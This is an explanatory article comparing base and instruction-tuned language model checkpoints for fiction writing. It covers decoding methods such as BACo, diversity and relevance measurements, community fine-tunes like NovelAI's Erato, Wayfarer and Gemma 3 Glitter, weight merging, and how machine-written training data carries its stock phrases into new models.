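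The extra variety came with lower relevance, a measure of how well a story fits its prompt. Relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 for Llama 3.1 and also fell for the other four models. Some of the added variety may therefore come from stories drifting from their prompts. The human comparison, in which CreativeInstruct won on creativity 70.3% of the time, can't rule this out. The students disagreed so much about quality that the researchers left those votes out, and the 57.4% preference for CreativeInstruct on diversity could easily be chance.

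Also surprisingly, a model trained on BACo's answers wrote more varied stories than BACo itself. The researchers suggest that it learned a more general version of the switching. Further fine-tuning on thousands of writing requests may instead have weakened the aligned model's habits, regardless of which model wrote the answers. Training a copy of the aligned model on its own answers to the same requests would test this, but the experiment did not include that control.

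### Why BACo did badly in the second test

In the *CreativeInstruct* results for Llama 3.1, BACo's stories were closer together in embedding distance than the aligned model's, and the names in them were no more varied. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but their coverage measure summarizes a range of thresholds, while *CreativeInstruct* tested BACo at one threshold, which it doesn't report. A very low threshold would leave most of the writing to the aligned model. That probably isn't the full explanation, because BACo's relevance and coherence fell well below the aligned model's, so the base model must have had some influence.

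The choice of model may matter more. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, for their main tests. Llama 3.1 was also the model for which conformative decoding failed to make stories for the same prompt more varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues point out that this model had lost the least variety in post-training, so there was less to recover. But that can't explain everything, since BACo increased embedding distance for one Qwen model, from 0.290 to 0.348, and reduced it for another, from 0.399 to 0.265.

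The conflict is also smaller than it seems, because BACo's advantage on stories was weak in Wang and colleagues' own tests. A writer has better reason to try BACo for short pieces or lists of ideas than for a long story.

### Where the models disagree

Wang and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2023) and Fei and colleagues (2025), who found that base and aligned models agree on most next tokens. Many of the differences were in style, such as line breaks and function words. Post-training can still change more than style, because two models can agree on the most likely word and write very different sets of stories. If "lighthouse" is the most likely word for both models, but has a 20% chance in the base model and a 90% chance in the aligned model, then in 50 stories the base model would choose it about 10 times and the aligned model about 45.

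In BACo, routers that relied on the base model's uncertainty worked better than ones that relied on the aligned model's, probably because the aligned model is confident at most points. Asking an aligned model directly whether the next word could vary worked even less well. This method's Coverage on NoveltyBench was 0.278, compared with 0.451 for choosing at random. The base model's probabilities therefore seem to contain information about how a text could continue that is hard to get from the aligned model.

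The base model's share of the writing was highest at the start of a text and fell as the text went on. This may suit plot, since a story has to introduce its characters and problems before it can resolve them. It could hurt voice, because the aligned model writes more of the later text. In the *New Yorker* experiment, aligned Olmo models drifted into their own style even after reading most of a human story, so an unusual opening by a base model may not stop an aligned model from doing the same.

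None of the three papers measured voice. Embeddings mostly capture content, turning points capture structure, and the plot comparison ignores wording by design. One set of examples from *CreativeInstruct* suggests voice can stay much the same when other things change. Given a prompt for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the aligned model began four of its five stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence", compared with one of five for CreativeInstruct. But three of CreativeInstruct's stories contain the phrase "something was off", compared with one of the aligned model's.

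A researcher could test this properly with the style measure from the *New Yorker* study, by having BACo continue the same stories at several thresholds and comparing the style of the first and last few hundred words with the human author's. If the match got worse towards the end even at thresholds where the base model was used often, letting the base model choose the uncertain words would not be enough to keep a voice.

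## Community fiction models built on base and instruct checkpoints

Running two models for every word is slow and expensive, so hobbyists and small companies usually want one model that writes fiction by itself. Few can afford to pretrain one, so most download a published checkpoint and fine-tune it on stories. Many developers publish both a base and an aligned ("instruct" or "it") version of the same model, so the first decision is which one to start from.

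An aligned checkpoint already answers requests, takes turns in a conversation and stops when it has finished. Some fiction training can adjust its prose, but its habits from post-training may survive. A base checkpoint has fewer of those habits to remove, but the maker has to teach it to follow requests, and it may keep repeating itself or drifting if the training is too short.

Research outside fiction suggests that a base model can catch up with an aligned one in ability. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) gave base and aligned versions of several models the same training. The aligned versions learned faster, but the final scores differed by only about 2% on average. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a model for scientific work, describes one test in which both starting points led to similar results and another in which the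 aligned checkpoint did better, possibly because its earlier training had improved its coding. Neither comparison scored prose, so they don't show whether an aligned model's style also fades with further training.

### NovelAI's three starting points

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, has built models from scratch, from a base checkpoint, and from an aligned checkpoint. NovelAI's *Models* describes Kayra, from July 2023, as an in-house model with 13 billion parameters, trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens. Its successor, Erato, came out in September 2024 and started from the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B.

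NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) explains the change. The company had been researching its own new model when Meta released Llama 3, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the company thought it made more sense to build on Llama 3. NovelAI planned to continue the pretraining with 400 to 500 billion tokens of its own data, to suit the model to novels, niche subjects and some Japanese. It then fine-tuned Erato on a separate set of stories.

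This took more computing than pretraining Kayra, according to NovelAI. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$\text{Kayra: } 6\times(13\times10^{9})\times(1.6\times10^{12})\approx1.2\times10^{23}$$

$$\text{Erato: } 6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(4.5\times10^{11})\approx1.9\times10^{23}$$

with the middle of the planned range for Erato. Few hobbyists could pay for that, so Erato is evidence of what a company can do with a base checkpoint, not of what a small fine-tune would achieve.

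In March 2026, NovelAI released Xialong, a fine-tune of GLM-4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu. NovelAI calls GLM-4.6 an instruct model, but claims that Xialong gives more varied names and genuinely different results when a writer retries a passage, and contrasts this with models trained by reinforcement learning. If the claim is right, training on stories can restore some variety to an aligned model. NovelAI gives no measurements, but it also offers the original GLM-4.6, so a subscriber could test the claim by giving both models the same opening, retrying it twenty times and counting the distinct names.

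### Magnum and Wayfarer

Anthracite, a group that publishes free models, has used both kinds of checkpoint for its Magnum series, which aims to reproduce the prose of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus. The group built the first Magnum by training the aligned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B on 55 million tokens of role-play for one and a half passes. Anthracite's *magnum v2 12b* started from the base version of Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. For version 4 at the same size, the group used Nemo's aligned "instruct" version, according to the hosting company Featherless' *anthracite-org/magnum-v4-12b* (2024).

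Any difference between the two 12-billion-parameter Magnums could come from the starting checkpoint or from something else that Anthracite changed over two generations. The group's return to an aligned checkpoint suggests that it found no decisive advantage in the base one, at least for imitating Claude.

Players of Latitude's text-adventure game AI Dungeon kept saying that aligned models were too nice and never let them fail or die. Latitude blames RLHF for training models away from darkness, violence and conflict, and presents *Wayfarer-12B* as the remedy. To make it, Latitude fine-tuned the Nemo base model in two stages. The first used 180,000 examples of instructions and answers in chat format. The second used equal parts of text adventures and role-play, all written by language models.

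Latitude produced the adventures by having one model narrate and another play the user. Neither model could see the other's instructions, so the player could surprise the narrator. Five types of player played each scenario from different starting situations. A game ended after 8,000 tokens or when the main character died, and failure was frequent.

Latitude says players liked Wayfarer even more than it had expected, and AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer-2-12B* lists the same base model as the sequel's starting point. But the danger in Wayfarer's stories could come from the adventures it was trained on, and an aligned Nemo trained on the same data might kill players' characters just as often. Wayfarer's training data is also all in the second person and present tense, and Latitude warns that other styles may work less well.

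### A model that writes whole books

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues at Pageshift Entertainment give the fullest argument for starting from a base model. They trained the base version of Ministral 3 14B to write novels. They argue that fiction needs characters who lie, narrators who mislead and facts that the author holds back, while post-training rewards honest and direct answers. They expect an aligned model to explain too much and settle its conflicts too soon, and a base model to have less of this behaviour to overwrite.

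The training data came from about 6,000 public-domain books on Project Gutenberg. Aligned Qwen3 models summarized each book scene by scene, then by chapter and as a whole, and wrote a request that the book might have answered. Training reversed this order, so the model learned to start from the request, write increasingly detailed plans and finish with the original author's text. Plans made up 39% of the 649 million tokens and human prose 60%.

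The base model also had post-training habits. After training only on this material, it solved about half of a standard set of school mathematics problems when prompted in an instruction format. It also put real historical figures into historical fiction when the story didn't need them. Zierstek and colleagues suspect that Ministral's pretraining included instruction data, as Olmo 3's did, and are considering using an older base model or one of their own.

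They also trained until the model's continuations had low entropy, because earlier work suggested that this improves long texts. This training deliberately concentrates probability on fewer continuations than the base checkpoint may have started with, so the model is a poor test of the claim that base models are more varied.

### The book model's benchmark

Zierstek and colleagues compared first chapters by their own model, by GPT-5.5 and by Claude Opus 4.8 on 360 requests, a third of them for fan fiction. They used seven tests drawn from narrative theory, such as whether a character responds to an obstacle and whether the point of view stays clear. Because they think language models can't reliably tell good writing from bad, they used one only to extract facts from each chapter, and fixed rules decided whether the chapter passed. For the baker story, the facts might be that he wants to keep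 his oven, that the council objects and that he hides the oven behind a false wall.

The book model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and had the highest score of any model on four. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on the other three, which were keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the viewpoint. The most striking result was on the test of whether a chapter left an important question open, which 32.2% of the book model's chapters passed, compared with under 8% for each of the other two models. With 360 requests, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

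Fixed rules should reduce the effect of a judge's preference for polished prose, though the result still depends on what the extracting model picks out. The tests favour plots built from goals, obstacles and delayed answers, so a quiet opening about a man watching bread rise might fail several of them. None of the seven tests measures variety between stories or the quality of a sentence. Most of the training books are about a century old or more, and a chapter could pass every test and still sound dated.

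These results don't show how much the base checkpoint contributed, because the book model also had training on thousands of human novels and a planning method that GPT-5.5 and Claude lacked. The results also lack a comparison with an aligned Ministral trained on the same books.

The model also lost track of its plans. Zierstek and colleagues rated how well each step followed the one before, on a scale of 1 to 7 that they converted to percentages:

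| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to a short preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| From the preview to the book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| From the book plan to the first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

A score of 39.2% corresponds to about 3.4 out of 7. Zierstek and colleagues found that the match between each chapter and its plan fell from 73.1% in the first chapter to 50.8% in the last one they scored, which they consider too low for reliable books. Their evidence of improvement is therefore limited so far to the openings of novels.

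Scores for hobbyist models are harder to use. The maker of *Llama-3.1-70B-Euryale-v2.2*, a role-play model, thought Meta had "overcooked" the aligned Llama 3.1 and called the base version weird. NC-Bench's *Llama 3.1 Euryale 70B v2.2 via OpenRouter* gives the finished model 22.95% for creative writing. Showing which checkpoint was the worse starting point would require a second Euryale trained on the same data from the other checkpoint.

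### The same stories, two starting points

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between allura-org's *G3 Glitter 12B* and *Gemma 3 Confetti 12B*, made by a hobbyist called ToastyPigeon. Glitter is a creative-writing model trained from the aligned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B on about 20 million tokens of plain story text and 13.5 million of role-play in chat format, according to Featherless' *allura-org/Gemma-3-Glitter-12B*. ToastyPigeon then trained Confetti from the Gemma 3 base model on the same mix.

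Confetti and Glitter don't match exactly. Confetti was also trained on a set of text adventures, according to a description of both models that Triangle104 reproduces in *Gemma-3-Starshine-12B-Q8_0-GGUF*. Glitter is an average of two separately trained models, one for stories and one for role-play, and ToastyPigeon doesn't mention any averaging for Confetti.

In *G3 Starshine 12B*, ToastyPigeon credits Glitter with following instructions and Confetti with "free-spirit prose", but says some hesitancy remained in Glitter. If that is right, training on the same fiction, about 34 million tokens of it, did not erase the difference between the checkpoints. The book model was trained on about 20 times as much text, so longer training might still have closed the gap.

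The evidence is one person's opinion, and that person knew which model was which. There is little user feedback to compare it with, because few people seem to have tried Confetti by itself. Hugging Face, which hosts both models, showed 95 downloads of Confetti in a month and 525 of Glitter.

### Averaging the weights

ToastyPigeon's next step was to combine the two models. If A is a weight in the model from the aligned checkpoint and B is the weight in the same position in the one from the base checkpoint, a linear merge sets the new weight to

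$$W=\alpha B+(1-\alpha)A$$

and does this for every weight in the network. With α at 0.5, values of 0.20 and 0.26 become 0.23. This can work because the two models share their pretraining, so a weight in a given position usually does a similar job in both. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

A merged model runs as fast as either parent, unlike BACo or conformative decoding. But the maker loses control over what each parent contributes. A network's output is not a simple function of its weights, so averaging the parents' weights does not necessarily produce a style halfway between theirs.

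ToastyPigeon tried several ways of merging Glitter and Confetti and was surprised that a 50/50 average worked best. The result, Starshine, has more novel-like prose than an alternative merge of the two, *G3 Starshine 12B - Alt*, but it tends to write the user's character as well as its own. A base model would do the same, because one author normally writes every character in a novel. The Alt version keeps the characters separate more reliably in turn-based chat.

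allura-org made the larger *Gemma 3 Glitter 27B* by averaging Google's base and aligned weights equally, then training the merged model. It reports that the merge weakened both instruction-following and the tendency to avoid certain kinds of fiction, and made the prose more natural. Prompts of 100 to 500 tokens worked well, but detailed prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens often confused the model. A writer with a long style guide might therefore prefer a model built from fully aligned weights.

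Some merges use only models trained from an aligned checkpoint. *Anthology 31B* combines three storywriting models, all trained from the aligned version of Gemma 4 31B. Its merge method, Model Stock, calculates how far each model has moved from that starting point. The three may have picked up different voices in training, but any habit they all kept from the aligned checkpoint will probably survive the merge.

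*gemma 4 12b full cpt* could be used in the opposite approach. Its maker continued pretraining the Gemma 4 12B base model on stories and chat logs, partly adult fiction, and published the changes as a small add-on for other people to merge or fine-tune. The average loss fell from 2.42 to 2.25, a modest change that makes a typical token of this material about 1.2 times as likely as before. The model still completes text instead of following instructions.

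### Style that arrives with the training data

If a maker starts from a base checkpoint to avoid an aligned model's style, fine-tuning on text that an aligned model wrote can bring that style back. The model will imitate the names, plots and recurring phrases in that text.

Hamilton and Mimno's figures for the word "lighthouse", 51.2% of aligned models' stories and 0.09% of human ones, give an idea of the size of the effect. If a share s of the training stories came from such models and the rest from people, a model that copied its data faithfully would use the word in this share of its own stories:

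$$0.512\,s+0.0009\,(1-s)$$

| Training stories from aligned models | Stories with a lighthouse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 25.6% |
| All | 51.2% |

Even 1% would make lighthouses nearly seven times as common. The actual effect depends on how the maker obtained the stories, because the 51.2% comes from bare requests such as "Write a story". Latitude's varied scenarios and player types should produce fewer lighthouses. But they vary the situations more than the prose, so a narrator model can still describe a swamp and a palace with the same stock phrases.

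Zierstek and colleagues ran into the same problem with requests, which converged on similar wording, length and structure when a model wrote them freely. They therefore randomized the length, phrasing, layout and even spelling mistakes of each request before asking a model to write it. They also kept machine-written text out of the chapters, so the model they trained learned prose from human writing, although it learned planning from Qwen.

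Magnum is meant to inherit Claude's style. Its 12-billion-parameter version 2 started from a base model, but a writer who dislikes Claude's prose has no reason to expect a different style from it. *Trouper-v2-12B* is a role-play model trained from the Nemo base on a generated dataset. Its maker claims that it sounds "like writing — not like AI". Careful selection of the training data could make that true, but starting from a base model doesn't guarantee it.

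Training on human writing also has a drawback. *Austral 70B* was trained mostly on light novels and other books, with very little synthetic text. Its maker preferred its style to anything else they had used, but noticed problems with coherence. Austral started from another hobbyist's fine-tuned model, so these problems are not limited to models built on base checkpoints.

Newer base models may contain some of the style before any fine-tuning. Milička and colleagues suggest that davinci-002 matched human writing well partly because it was the last model they tested that was trained without synthetic text from earlier language models. Web pages now include a lot of chatbot prose, and developers deliberately add more during midtraining. A hobbyist can filter the fine-tuning data but can't change what the developer used for pretraining.

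### A test that would separate the causes

The makers agree that a base checkpoint gives looser prose and weaker control than an instruct checkpoint, and ToastyPigeon saw this difference after training both kinds on nearly the same data. But makers choose what to publish, judge their own models and often change the checkpoint, data and method together. Their reports are therefore only weak evidence that a base checkpoint will produce better fiction, though they are a good reason to try one.

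A proper test would take the base and aligned versions of one model and train separate copies of each on stories by people and on stories by aligned models, with the same requests and similar lengths in both sets. Of the four resulting models, the two from the base checkpoint should resemble each other if the starting point matters most, while the two trained on human stories should resemble each other if the data matters most.

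All four would need the same number of training tokens, prompt format and sampling settings. A learning rate that suits an aligned checkpoint may be too low to steady a base one, so each model should get the same number of attempts to find its best rate. Saving checkpoints after 30 million, 300 million and 3 billion tokens would show whether the base model's faults and the aligned model's habits fade at the same speed. Merging the two models trained on human stories, with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, would show whether prose and control change gradually or one of them collapses early.

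Readers should see several stories from each model together, without knowing which model wrote them, and judge voice and variety separately from quality. The researchers should also report how many stories looped, drifted or ignored the request before any selection, because a game has to respond to every player and can't discard failed stories as a novelist can.
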